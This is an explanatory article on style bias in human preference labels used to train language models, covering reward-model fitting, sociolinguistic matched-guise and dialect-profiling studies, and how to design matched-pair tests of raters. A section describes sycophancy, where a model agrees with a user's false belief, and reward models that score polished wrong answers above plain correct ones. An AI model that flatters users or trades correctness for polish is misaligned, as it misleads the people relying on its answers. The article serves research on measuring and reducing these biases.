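# Register and polish bias in human feedback on model outputs

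## Preference labels, and what counts as a style bias in them

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a huge body of writing, then train it further so that its answers suit the people who will use it. In much of this later training, people read two answers to the same question and pick the one they think is better. The model can learn to reproduce whatever influences those choices. Style is a likely influence, because people may prefer a formal, confident, neatly laid-out answer to a plainer one that is at least as correct.

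### From two answers to a label

A rater, also called an annotator, labeller or crowdworker, is a person who scores or compares model answers. A preference label records a rater's judgment that one answer to a prompt is better than another.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how such labels were made for NVIDIA's open dataset of 40,476 comparisons. The team took prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations and had two different models answer each one. Three to five raters independently scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and explained their scores in a sentence or two. The scale has no zero, so a rater who saw no difference had to favor one answer or reject the pair as invalid. Raters could search the web to check facts but could not use a language model. The team then kept the three scores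 that agreed best, dropped the pair if those still differed too much, and otherwise rounded their average. If the average rounded to zero, the team treated the pair as a tie and excluded it from training.

Filtering of this kind removes careless and eccentric votes, but not a bias that the raters share. If all three favour the answer with headings, the label passes the filter with perfect agreement. The dataset's high agreement score (a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) is therefore no evidence that its raters ignored style.

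Other projects use other scales. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on this kind of training, Nathan Lambert contrasts an eight-point scale without a tie, from Anthropic's early work, with a five-point scale that lets people call two answers about the same. Without a tie option, raters have to record even a faint preference as a win.

### From labels to a reward model

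People can't rate every answer a model produces in training, so developers use a reward model instead. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r, that predicts how much people would like the answer. Wang and colleagues built theirs from an existing language model, adding a layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into r.

The link between scores and labels is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

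P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer an even chance of being preferred, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. A training program fits the model by adjusting its parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the sum of −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the labels. The penalty is largest when the model scores the rejected answer far above the chosen one.

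The formula doesn't include the reason an answer won. If answers with headings win slightly more often than their content warrants, a reward model fits the labels better by giving headings extra score. If that extra is 0.4, the formula predicts that an answer with headings will beat one with equal content and no headings about 60% of the time. According to Lambert, a reward model compresses many things into one number, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the rater's culture and the interface the rater used.

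Some newer reward models write a critique before they score. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes a reward model of this kind that receives a higher reward in training the closer its scores are to human scores. It is still trained to match human labels, including the taste they reflect.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then repeats a loop in which the language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. NVIDIA used 16 answers per prompt. The reward model compared each answer with the next, and the last with the first, so that every answer appeared once in first position and once in second, in case position affected the scores.

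### Where human ratings still enter training

Human ratings are now one of several sources of reward. A computer can check a maths answer against a known solution or run a program against tests. For open-ended questions, an AI judge can mark an answer against a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026).

NVIDIA used several of these on a single model. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, it used automatic checks for competition maths, code and multiple-choice science questions, and an AI judge for long documents and subtle instructions. A separate RLHF stage used a reward model that NVIDIA had trained on HelpSteer3, on votes from Arena (a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers) and on synthetic safety examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the same mix. The HelpSteer3 answers came from models that were popular in August 2024, so people's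 opinions of fairly old answers still influenced a model in 2026.

Human feedback is still needed because automatic checks cannot assess every quality of an output. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose pace, plot and creativity no program can verify.

The leading closed laboratories disclose less. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that workers from data platforms help improve its models through “preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing”, but gives no figure for how much weight the preference selections carry. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions and data that the company created with experienced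 professionals, but doesn't mention preference labels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for reasoning but not where the rewards come from. An outsider can be confident that preference labels still matter at Anthropic and that people supply training data at OpenAI, but can't tell whether the people at OpenAI do so by comparing answers.

Human preferences can also influence feedback indirectly. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that writes marking criteria for research reports. In training, the model earns a reward when its criteria rank the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. An AI judge then applies the criteria, so no human rates anything at that stage. But if the people who supplied the preferences favored reports for their polish, the criteria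 may well do the same.

### Register, polish and assertiveness

"Style" covers several things that a rater might reward. Register is the variety of language that people use for a setting or audience, such as formal, technical or casual. A prestige register is one that a community links with education or authority, such as formal standard English. Polish is surface finish, which here means fluent grammar, length, headings, lists, bold type and citations. Assertiveness is how confidently an answer states its claims, whether or not they are true.

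Here is one answer, written four ways, to the question of what temperature water boils at on a mountain 3,000 metres high.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | It boils at about 90 °C, because the air pressure up there is lower. |
| Formal register | The boiling point is approximately 90 °C, owing to the reduced atmospheric pressure at that elevation. |
| More polish | **Boiling point at 3,000 m** • **Temperature:** about 90 °C • **Cause:** lower air pressure |
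| More assertive | It boils at about 90 °C, because the air pressure up there is lower. There is no doubt about this. |

Every version gives the same temperature and the same cause, so a rater judging only correctness has no reason to prefer one. These stylistic features often occur together in real answers, but they don't have to. A text message full of slang can express complete certainty, and academic prose is formal and full of hedges (words such as "probably" that signal uncertainty).

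### The bias, defined

Style bias is the change in an answer's chance of winning when its style changes and its content does not, where the rater's task was to judge content. Let A and A′ be two versions of one answer with the same content, and let B be a fixed competitor. Then:

bias = P(A′ beats B) − P(A beats B)

A positive figure means the rater rewards the style of A′. When raters compare A and A′ directly, an unbiased rater picks each half the time, and the bias is how far the rate of choosing A′ is from 50%. Two such versions form a matched pair, the basic tool for testing raters.

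A style bias distorts preference labels most when the difference in content between two answers is small or hard to see. The extra 0.4 points for headings raise an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 60% in an even match, but only from about 95% to 97% when the answer already leads by three points.

*DynaCF* (2026) applies nearly the same idea to reward models. It keeps the prompt and the losing answer fixed, rewrites the winning answer to neutralise its formatting, wordiness or tone, and records how much the winner's lead changes and whether the result flips. Counting only flips would miss many of these changes. If removing the headings cuts a lead from 0.5 to 0.1, the same answer still wins, but the predicted chance that a human rater prefers it drops from 62% to about 52%. Because *DynaCF* uses the absolute size of the change, it can show that a reward model is sensitive to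 style, but not which style the model favours.

Wang and colleagues found a bias that fits the definition well when they tested their English reward model on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with flawed ones and varies the length and formatting of both. When both answers were long and unformatted, the model picked the correct one 83.3% of the time. Adding headings, bold type and lists to the flawed answer lowered this to 75.8%, a drop of 7.5 percentage points. Length seemed to matter far more. The model preferred a short correct answer to a short flawed one 84.6% of the time, but to a long flawed one only 59.8% of the time. The effect of length is harder to isolate, though, because longer answers usually contain more material, and some of the drop may be a response to that.

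### Hard cases

The definition depends heavily on the phrase “its content does not”. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) tries to make the distinction exact by splitting an answer's attributes into legitimate ones, which should drive the reward and depend on the question and answer together, and spurious ones, which should not and depend on the answer alone. This suggests a rough check. A preference for bullet points is more suspicious if it stays constant whatever the user asked than if it appears only for recipes and instructions. But the formal argument also assumes that legitimate attributes have no effect on spurious ones, which is too simple, because completeness tends to make an answer longer.

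Whether a preference for a certain layout is a mistake depends on what the rater was asked to judge. For example, a rater might compare two answers that give the same eight steps for resetting a router, and prefer the numbered list to the dense paragraph because it is easier to follow. That is a good reason if the rater was asked which answer would serve the user better, but not if they were asked which answer has the right steps. Simple measures of style can't capture whether a layout is useful. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. These counts are easy to compute and reproduce, but they don't distinguish the router list from a list that doesn't help the reader.

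Removing a hedge that reports real uncertainty changes an answer's content. If the evidence for a date is weak, "probably 1194" and "1194" are different claims, so the two answers are not a matched pair. A rater who prefers the bare date has preferred an overstatement, which is arguably a worse fault than preferring bold type. But a hedge can also be empty, as in "water might possibly boil at about 90 °C up there", which understates a well-established fact and which a rater may fairly mark down. We therefore cannot call a preference for assertive answers a style bias without knowing how much certainty the evidence supports. The assertive version in the table is acceptable only because the physics is settled.

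Lambert gives the prompt “Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase.” One answer obeys and the other uses capitals, so a program can label the lowercase one as the winner. Style alone decides the result, and the label is right because the user made style part of the task. Most requests are less explicit. Someone who asks for a cover letter presumably wants formal prose, even if they don't say so. The rater then has to guess what style suits the setting, and a general preference for formal standard English can be mistaken for good judgement.

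A more technical term may mainly change the register, or it may make the content more precise. Replacing “heart attack” with “myocardial infarction” mostly changes the register. Replacing “stroke” with “ischaemic stroke” changes the content, because an ischaemic stroke is caused by a blocked vessel rather than a bleed, and the two need different treatment. One test is whether one version could be true while the other is false. Rating forms do not always separate these cases. The highest mark on the language-complexity scale that Wang and colleagues gave their raters covers both technically relevant vocabulary and “elevated language”, so an answer can reach it by being exact or merely by sounding grand.

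### When a taste for style is a labelling error

Lambert describes preferences as what to use when there is no right answer, and gives two short poems about an optimistic goldfish as an example. A rater who prefers the poem with the better rhythm has not made a mistake, because rhythm is a large part of the point of a poem. Developers sometimes want to reward style too, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* lists style choices and answer length as possible targets besides correctness.

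Preferring the more polished answer is dangerous when the question is about a drug dose. If a rater picks a polished answer with the wrong dose over a plainer one with the right dose, the label favors the wrong answer, and a reward model will fit that label as closely as any other. When both answers are right, the harm builds more slowly. No single label is wrong in a way that matters to the user, but thousands of them together train the reward model to treat polish as part of quality.

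Preference labels for code can be sound for one purpose and poor for another. Wang and colleagues told their code raters to consider, on top of the standard guidelines, whether a program had enough comments and followed an established coding style. This is sensible for working programmers, since somebody has to read the code later. The team then trained a reward model on those labels alone. On RM-Bench, it chose correctly 94.0% of the time when the better answer also had the advantage in length or formatting, but only 52.2% of the time when the worse answer had it. Guessing would score 50%. The model scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, a second benchmark that tests only correctness. The raters followed their guidelines, but it would be a mistake to use their votes to measure whether code works.

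Anyone judging a dataset for style bias needs its annotation instructions as well as its labels. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators score correctness, clarity, complexity and verbosity separately, then give an overall helpfulness score that takes all of them into account. A style effect in the correctness score would be an error, but some style effect in the overall score is intended because that score includes clarity and verbosity.

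Many rating instructions are vague. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. They add that asking the same person twice will not expose the problem, because someone can apply an unintended reading consistently. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "well presented" would pass such a test. Whether that rater is biased depends on what the people who wrote the question wanted to know, and if they never decided, statistical analysis cannot settle it.

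### Sycophancy is a different fault

Sycophancy is agreement with the user's views at the expense of the truth. It often appears alongside style bias, since both can make a worse answer more pleasant to read. But a sycophantic answer doesn't have to be polished. If a user insists that water boils at 100 °C everywhere, an answer that agrees is false even in plain, casual, unformatted prose. A test for sycophancy changes the user's stated opinion and keeps the answer fixed, while a test for style bias changes the answer's wording and keeps the user the same.

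Experiments can blur the distinction between style bias and sycophancy. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats length and sycophancy as separate problems and defines sycophancy much as above. But to add sycophancy to the training data, the researchers attached one fixed sycophantic phrase to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. A reward model could exploit that pattern by detecting the phrase, without using any information about what the user believes or whether the answer gives way to it. Resistance to the phrase is useful, but it is closer to resistance to a style cue than to evidence that a model will contradict a user who is wrong.

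## What matched-guise and linguistic-profiling studies found

Psychologists were measuring reactions to style decades before anyone collected preference labels. Their main method is the matched-guise test, in which one speaker delivers the same message in two language varieties and listeners rate each version. The two versions are like a matched pair of model answers, except that listeners usually rate the speaker instead of the message.

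### One voice, two languages

The psychologist Wallace Lambert and three colleagues introduced the matched-guise method in 1960 with an experiment in Montreal. Soukup quotes their procedure in *On matching speaker (dis)guises*. Four bilingual men each recorded a two-and-a-half-minute passage of philosophical prose, once in French and once in English. Two more men recorded it in one language each, as practice and filler. The researchers played each bilingual man's two recordings as far apart as possible and told listeners they would hear ten different voices.

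The listeners were students from the Montreal area, some English-speaking and some French-speaking. They rated each voice on desirable traits such as intelligence and dependability, using a six-point scale from "very little" to "very much". For each listener, the researchers subtracted a man's rating in French from his rating in English. A rating of 5 for intelligence in English and 2 in French gave a difference of +3. Because the man and the message were the same, a consistent difference suggested that listeners were responding to the language.

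Preston's *Evaluational Reactions to English, Canadian French and European French Voices* (1963) found that both groups of students rated the English guises more favourably. The French Canadian students rated men lower when they spoke French, the students' own language. The ratings correlated only weakly with the students' scores on separate attitude measures, so Wallace Lambert's team concluded that the ratings reflected stereotypes shared by the whole community.

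Kircher (2014), in *Thirty Years After Bill 101*, attributes the result to Montreal's economy at the time. English speakers held a disproportionate share of the well-paid jobs, and French speakers had to learn English to advance. Kircher adds that subordinate groups often absorb the wider society's low opinion of them.

Preston points out that the English guises in the experiment all sounded middle-class, while the French ones ranged from Parisian French to a lower-class, backwoods variety of Canadian French. Some of the penalty may therefore have been for class.

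Preston ran a follow-up with eight bilinguals, four men and four women, who all sounded educated and middle-class in both languages. In French, half spoke Canadian French and half spoke the French of France. The listeners were 80 English Canadian and 92 French Canadian students. The French Canadians generally rated the Canadian French guises below the matching English guises, but rated the European French guises above their matching English guises. They were evidently penalising a low-prestige variety of French rather than French itself. Ease of understanding is also unlikely to explain the ratings, because these students rated the variety they heard every day lowest.

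The pattern had exceptions. French Canadian women rated men higher on ambition, self-confidence and sense of humour when the men spoke Canadian French than when they spoke English. English Canadian listeners thought women sounded more intelligent and self-confident in Canadian French than in English, but tended to prefer the men in English.

Preston also asked listeners to guess each speaker's height. English Canadians of both sexes judged the same men taller when they spoke English than when they spoke Canadian French. This looks like a halo effect, where a general impression influences judgements of separate qualities. Individual voices also affected listeners' judgements. In nearly every comparison, Preston found almost twice as many significant differences between speakers as between languages.

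### Sounding competent and sounding likeable

Researchers often distinguish between a language's status and its solidarity. In Kircher's account, a language has status if it is useful for getting ahead, and solidarity if it makes people feel attached to a group and part of it. When listeners rate speakers, status tends to influence traits such as intelligence and education, while solidarity tends to influence traits such as friendliness. Listeners can therefore rate speakers of a prestige variety as more intelligent but less friendly than other speakers.

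Status and solidarity ratings can also change separately. In 1977, Bill 101 reinforced French as Quebec's only official language and made it the main language of work and education. Kircher reports that in a 1984 matched-guise experiment, French speakers still rated English higher on status but now rated both languages equally on solidarity. By 2004, another such experiment found that they rated English higher on both measures. In Kircher's own 2007 study of 147 young Montrealers, English again had more status. The respondents seemed to know that attachment to French was socially desirable, but their more private attitudes favoured English.

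Soukup found a clearer split in Austria in 2012, when 123 students at the University of Vienna listened to a man and two women, each reading a one-minute argument about genetically engineered food in standard Austrian German and then in dialect. The students rated each reading on 22 five-point scales. They thought all three speakers sounded more educated but more arrogant in the standard, and more honest, natural and relaxed but coarser in dialect. The man's score for being educated fell from 3.78 in the standard to 2.90 in dialect, while his score for honesty rose from 3.78 to 4.25.

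Ratings for trustworthiness did not follow those for education. Two of the speakers were rated about equally trustworthy in both varieties, and the third was rated more trustworthy in dialect. The third speaker was also not rated more intelligent or competent in the standard, although the other two were. Soukup suspects that something about that speaker's recording, such as pitch or tone of voice, affected the ratings. The students always heard the standard version first, so the order may also have contributed to the differences.

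These results make it risky to predict that people will prefer the more formal of two answers. Someone judging which answer sounds better informed may choose differently from someone judging which is more pleasant to read, even if both are responding only to style.

### One caller, three dialects

Linguistic profiling means inferring someone's social group from their language and treating them differently for it. Researchers can measure it through real decisions, whereas ratings on a form have no consequences for the listener. In the best-known study, *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification*, Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh (1999) tested whether landlords would offer a caller an appointment to view a flat.

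John Baugh, who is Black and grew up in inner-city Philadelphia and Los Angeles, made the calls himself. He can speak three dialects: African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak; Chicano English, which is associated with Mexican Americans; and Standard American English. He found landlords through newspaper advertisements in five parts of the San Francisco area and called each of them three times, once in each dialect, in random order and at least half an hour apart. He opened every call with the same sentence about the advertised apartment but gave a different name and return number for each dialect.

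The table shows how often the landlords agreed to an appointment, alongside figures from the 1990 census.

| Area | White residents | Black residents | AAE | Chicano English | Standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 31.7% | 42.9% | 79.3% | 61.9% | 57.6% |
| Oakland | 32.5% | 43.9% | 72.0% | 58.3% | 68.7% |
| San Francisco | 53.6% | 10.9% | 63.5% | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| Palo Alto | 84.9% | 2.9% | 48.3% | 31.9% | 63.1% |
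| Woodside | 94.7% | 0.3% | 28.7% | 21.8% | 70.1% |

The standard guise did moderately well everywhere. The AAE guise did 22 percentage points better than the standard guise in East Palo Alto and 41 points worse in Woodside. The size and direction of the gap depended on where the property was, and a single average across the region would have hidden most of this variation.

Purnell and colleagues compare each appointment rate with 50%. Comparing dialects within an area is more informative, because landlords in some areas may grant more or fewer appointments for reasons unrelated to dialect. The paper lists 989 calls in total, but the percentages suggest that this is the number in each dialect, which would make nearly 3,000 calls. Woodside's total is 87, and 28.7% of 87 is 25 appointments. If Baugh had divided the 87 calls equally among three dialects, no whole number of appointments would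 give that percentage. On either count, the gap between dialects in Woodside is too large to attribute to chance.

The study provides less evidence about the landlords themselves. It reports who lived in each area but not the ethnicity of the people who took the calls, and the areas presumably also differed in wealth and rents. Baugh knew the hypothesis and which guise he was using, so he could have unintentionally varied his manner.

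A second experiment tested whether Baugh was performing caricatures. The researchers mixed his recordings with those of 20 other speakers and asked 421 Stanford students to identify each speaker's ethnicity and gender from one sentence. Random guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. The students correctly identified Baugh's AAE guise 84% of the time, his Chicano guise 91% and his standard guise 86%, similar to their accuracy for the other speakers.

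Another 50 students, all white, heard only the word "hello", which lasted less than half a second. They chose the right dialect 72% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They recognised Baugh's Chicano "hello" much more often (80%) than his AAE one (46%), which they often took for standard. Purnell and colleagues suggest that this may be why landlords gave the Chicano guise fewer appointments than the AAE guise in every area, since listeners can only penalise a variety they notice.

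### Misspelt emails and health advice

Raters of model answers usually read text, so experiments on writing are closer to their task. Queen and Boland (2015), in *I think your going to like me*, gave 30 University of Michigan undergraduates twelve short emails that answered an advertisement for a housemate. Each email had a correct version, a version with two to four typing errors such as "abuot", and a version with two to four errors such as "your" for "you're". Different students saw different versions, and each student rated the writer and the email on twelve five-point scales.

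Three typing errors, such as "abuot" for "about", worsened the overall rating by about 0.36 points, and three errors such as "your" for "you're" worsened it by about 0.27. Both kinds lowered scores on a set of academic questions, which included how well the email read. Some of that is fair, because a misspelt email does read less well. Only the "your" errors lowered scores on a set of social questions, such as whether the writer seemed similar to the reader. Queen and Boland suspect that people excuse typing errors as slips but take errors like "your" as a sign of ignorance.

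In *If You're House Is Still Available, Send Me an Email*, Boland and Queen (2016) repeated the test with 83 American adults, whom they recruited online and paid $1 each. Three typing errors lowered the writer's ratings by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, and three "your" errors lowered them by 0.22. The researchers had hoped to see errors affect ratings of intelligence, friendliness, trustworthiness and other qualities differently, but the ratings were too closely correlated to show this. The readers seem mostly to have formed one general opinion of the writer, which is again what a halo effect would produce.

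Readers in this experiment may have penalized typing errors more simply because they were easier to notice. In a separate task, Queen and Boland asked students to correct emails that contained several kinds of error. The students fixed 66% of the typing errors but only 46% of errors such as "your" for "you're".

Age and education did not reliably affect how harshly the online readers judged errors. Personality did, but the evidence is fairly weak. Introverts penalised both kinds of error more than extraverts did, less agreeable people were harder on "your" errors, and conscientious people were harder on typing errors. These effects were small, the researchers tested many combinations, and several confidence intervals include zero. Screening raters by personality on this basis would be premature.

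In the student experiment, participants' ratings of the importance of good grammar did not predict who would penalise errors. In the online experiment, people who gave grammar the highest importance were more lenient towards typing errors. Together with the low correlations in the original Montreal study, these results suggest that asking raters about their attitudes to style is a poor substitute for measuring what they do.

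In *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties*, Witchel, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked readers about the text, whereas the housemate studies asked mainly about the writer. The researchers paid 100 people in Britain £1 each to read nine short posts about multiple sclerosis, in the style of a patients' forum, and rate how convincing each was on a slider from completely untrustworthy (0) to completely trustworthy (100). The instructions defined a trustworthy post as one the reader would be prepared to act on. Each post had zero, two or five spelling errors, which were chosen to be easy to notice but leave the meaning clear.

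Two spelling errors lowered trust by 5.91 points and five lowered it by 13.55, or nearly three points per error in both cases. The largest difference in trust due to the posts' content was about 29 points, so five errors had nearly half as much effect. The penalty probably stops growing at some point. Witchel and colleagues cite a study of professional recruiters in which ten errors in an application did no more harm than five.

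The researchers also ran the experiment with 30 more people and asked how they had decided. Nearly half mentioned spelling or grammar, while only a fifth said they had used what they already knew about the subject. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people could not answer, such as whether multiple sclerosis is preventable. Readers who don't know the answer have to rely on other cues, and because a person who is careless with spelling may be careless with facts too, the penalty could even be a sensible guess about strangers on a forum.

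The experiment had no correct answers to check readers' judgments against, so it can't show whether they would trust a correctly spelt false statement over a true one with spelling mistakes, which is the error that matters most in a preference label.

### Why readers might mark errors down

These penalties have two plausible explanations, with different consequences for model outputs. The first is that readers use the language to guess what kind of person wrote the text, and then judge the message by that person. The second is that errors make a text harder to read, and readers mistake the effort for a fault in the content. Boland and Queen cite an experiment in which people expected a recipe to be tastier and easier to make when it was printed in a simple font.

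Boland and Queen think that reading effort explains only part of the penalty, because it wouldn't account for the differences between personalities. Effort also explains the spoken studies poorly, since French Canadians should have found Canadian French easy to follow, and Baugh's landlords could presumably understand a request to see a flat in any of the three dialects.

If the social explanation is right, the penalty might shrink when readers know a machine wrote the text, since there is no person to look down on. Authorship should make no difference if the penalty comes from reading effort.

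### From people to model answers

None of these experiments used model answers, and preference labelling differs from them in several ways.

Raters are supposed to judge a text, not a person. Witchel and colleagues asked about the text and still found a penalty, so this difference matters less than it might seem. But their readers believed they were reading something in the style of a patient's post, so they could still have been judging the patient. The landlord study is a worse match, because a landlord who heard AAE and said the flat was taken may have intended to keep Black tenants out, whereas a rater who picks the more formal answer need not have any such purpose.

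Raters also know that a machine wrote both answers, so a plain or casual style isn't a sign of haste or limited schooling, as a person's misspelling may be. The closest evidence comes from Soukup, who told the Austrian students in advance that they would hear the same three people twice. The students still scored a speaker's education differently between recordings, even though they knew it had not changed. So people can keep responding to a style after they learn that it carries no information about the speaker.

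Soukup asked students how the speakers would come across to a public audience, so a student could describe a common stereotype without believing it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people know what a style conveys than that they would let it change their own judgment. Raters may also have a new reason to rely on style if they assume the more polished answer came from the stronger model.

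Both spelling studies paid their online readers for taking part, regardless of accuracy, and Witchel and colleagues told theirs that there were no right or wrong answers. A professional rater with written guidelines and web search, which the HelpSteer3 raters had, could well do better. But a financial incentive does not remove the effect on its own. Baugh's landlords had flats to fill, and many in Woodside still turned away a caller they would have welcomed in another dialect.

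The gap in style is also usually smaller in preference data. The experiments compare standard language with language that many people look down on, but current models seldom misspell words, and two answers to the same English prompt will normally both be in standard English. Raters more often choose between a clear answer and a grander one, or between a cautious answer and a bold one. A rater who dislikes "abuot" won't necessarily like "owing to the reduced atmospheric pressure", and the Austrian results suggest that extra formality could make raters like an answer a little less. None of these experiments varied how confidently the speaker or writer made a claim, so they provide no direct evidence of a bias towards assertiveness.

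The case for applying these findings to ratings of model outputs is strongest when a rater cannot check the content and one answer contains visible errors or a stigmatised dialect, because the rating task then most resembles the experiments. It is weakest for headings, long words and bold claims. The direction of a bias may also depend on the question, with raters favouring the formal answer when asked which is more accurate and the relaxed one when asked which they would rather receive.

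The penalty may also depend on who the raters are. The landlord study suggests that a team drawn from one community could produce a penalty that another team would not produce, or would even reverse. This is a reason to recruit raters from several communities, including speakers of the varieties that appear in the answers. But that may not be enough, because the Montreal students shared the prejudice against their own way of speaking.

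## How to test raters with matched pairs of answers

The spelling experiments couldn't show whether readers would choose a polished but wrong answer over a correct one in plain prose. A test of raters can show this if it uses questions with known answers and varies correctness and polish separately.

### Four versions of each answer

Each question has a correct answer and a wrong one, both written in a plain and a polished version, which makes a two-by-two grid. Here is an example for the question "Which blood vessels carry blood from the lungs to the heart?"

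| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The pulmonary veins do, and the blood in them is rich in oxygen. | **Vessels:** pulmonary veins • **Blood carried:** rich in oxygen |
| Wrong | The pulmonary arteries do, and the blood in them is rich in oxygen. | **Vessels:** pulmonary arteries • **Blood carried:** rich in oxygen |

Four versions can form six pairs. When both answers are plain and only one is correct, raters' choices show how well they spot the error. When both are correct and only one is polished, their choices show how much they like polish. The crossed pair, which sets the plain correct answer against the polished wrong one, matters most for training data because a rater who chooses by style there produces a false label.

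*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark on which Wang and colleagues tested their reward models, uses a similar grid with three styles: short, long, and long with headings and lists. It compares every correct version with every wrong one. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, a leading reward model at the time scored the correct answer higher in only 46.6% of pairs. The benchmark doesn't compare correct answers with each other, so it can't show how often a reward model scores the more elaborate answer higher when only style differs.

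Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) provide a precedent with people too. Their experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* had 5,151 participants and varied both whether a chatbot's answer was correct and what signs of confidence or sources came with it. They measured trust and perceived accuracy, not choices between two answers.

The same grid can be used to test for register bias, with a formal version in place of the polished one. It can be used to test for assertiveness bias only where the evidence settles the question.

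### Choosing questions and writing errors

The questions need an answer key, meaning an independent record of the correct answers. Suitable questions include maths problems with solutions, programming tasks with tests, and exam questions. The questions should also be about as hard for the raters as those in the real project. If every error is obvious, raters will reject the wrong answer however polished it is, and polish will seem harmless.

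Small, plausible errors work best. Liu and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat in which "entanglement" replaces "superposition". One reward model scored the correct sentence 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version with the same error 4.66.

If the correct answer comes from a strong model and the wrong one from a weak model, the two will differ in style throughout. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o for both answers in most subjects. For maths and code, they generated several answers to each question and used known solutions or tests to pick one correct answer and one wrong one. For general factual questions, they prompted the model to insert errors, had people check both answers, and dropped the question if either failed. They kept fewer than 200 of 519 questions, so a similar test might need three or four candidate questions for each finished item.

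### Rewriting without changing anything else

A language model can produce the different styles cheaply. For *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice for about $60. But the model also made unrequested changes. In one trial, the researchers filled a review with typos and asked only for a rewrite that didn't begin with a vowel. GPT-4o fixed the typos as well, and a reward model's score for the review rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Anyone comparing the original with the rewrite would have wrongly attributed the higher score to the change in opening letter.

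To solve this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the new review so that it began with a vowel again. This second rewrite also scored −5.6. Neither rewrite had typos, so comparing them correctly showed that the first letter made no difference. As the researchers added typos to more of the words, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it.

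To make a matched pair for a rater test, the tester has the model polish a draft and then rewrite the polished version in plain prose. Raters see only these two outputs, which will share the model's habits of punctuation and vocabulary. This also makes it harder for raters to choose an answer based on who they think wrote it. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people compared human scientific writing with versions that a model had improved, and most formed a guess about which was the model's.

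Rewriting twice cancels only the changes that the model makes both when it polishes and when it simplifies. If it adds a fact when it polishes and removes one when it simplifies, the two versions will still differ in content. This is a real risk because models learn which features occur together in human writing. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that an instruction to change one feature may therefore change others that usually accompany it. Polished writing often explains more, so a model told to polish an answer may well add an explanation.

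The safest way to add the error is last and by hand, by changing "veins" to "arteries" in both finished versions. The polished wrong answer then has the same layout as the polished correct one. Liu and colleagues didn't have this guarantee, and the long wrong answers to their general questions were 16% longer on average than the long correct ones (406 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, against 351). A simple swap won't work for a calculation in which one early mistake changes every later line, so the test designer has to carry the mistake through both versions.

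People can also write every version themselves. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models allocate money between fundraising appeals, used human-written appeals that differed in a single factor. Real appeals never come in such sets, and having a model write them could have made the test circular. Appeals written for a test are somewhat less realistic, though, and the writer's wording can influence the results. The researchers averaged over 15 separately written scenarios to reduce that influence, but one person wrote them all.

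### Two assumptions behind rewrites

Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, set out the conditions rewrites must meet to separate style from content. They studied 20,759 essays by American school students, in which better-off students scored 0.67 points higher than poorer ones on a six-point scale. They asked how much of that gap came from what the students argued and how much from how they wrote.

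GPT-4o rewrote every essay at six levels of writing quality, from barely intelligible to fluent. A statistical model trained on the human graders' scores then predicted a score for each version. The researchers made two assumptions about the rewrites:

- **Faithful content.** Every rewrite makes the same argument as the original, so any difference in score between versions of one essay comes from style.
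- **Uniform style shift.** Rewriting to a given level has the same average effect on the score, whatever the essay argues and whichever group its author belongs to.

If both hold, and if the effects of content and style on the score add together, then averaging the scores of an essay's six rewrites removes the differences in style between students. Any gap that remains between the groups must come from content. By this method, content accounted for 69% of the total gap, style for 26%, and differences in how graders scored the two groups for the other 5%.

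The researchers could check the second assumption. Moving from a lower level of writing to a higher one raised predicted scores by a few tenths of a point to well over a point. The rise was nearly the same for both groups, differing by only about a tenth of its size. But this check can't detect whether GPT-4o changed the content. If GPT-4o had strengthened every student's argument by the same amount, the two groups' scores would still have risen about equally.

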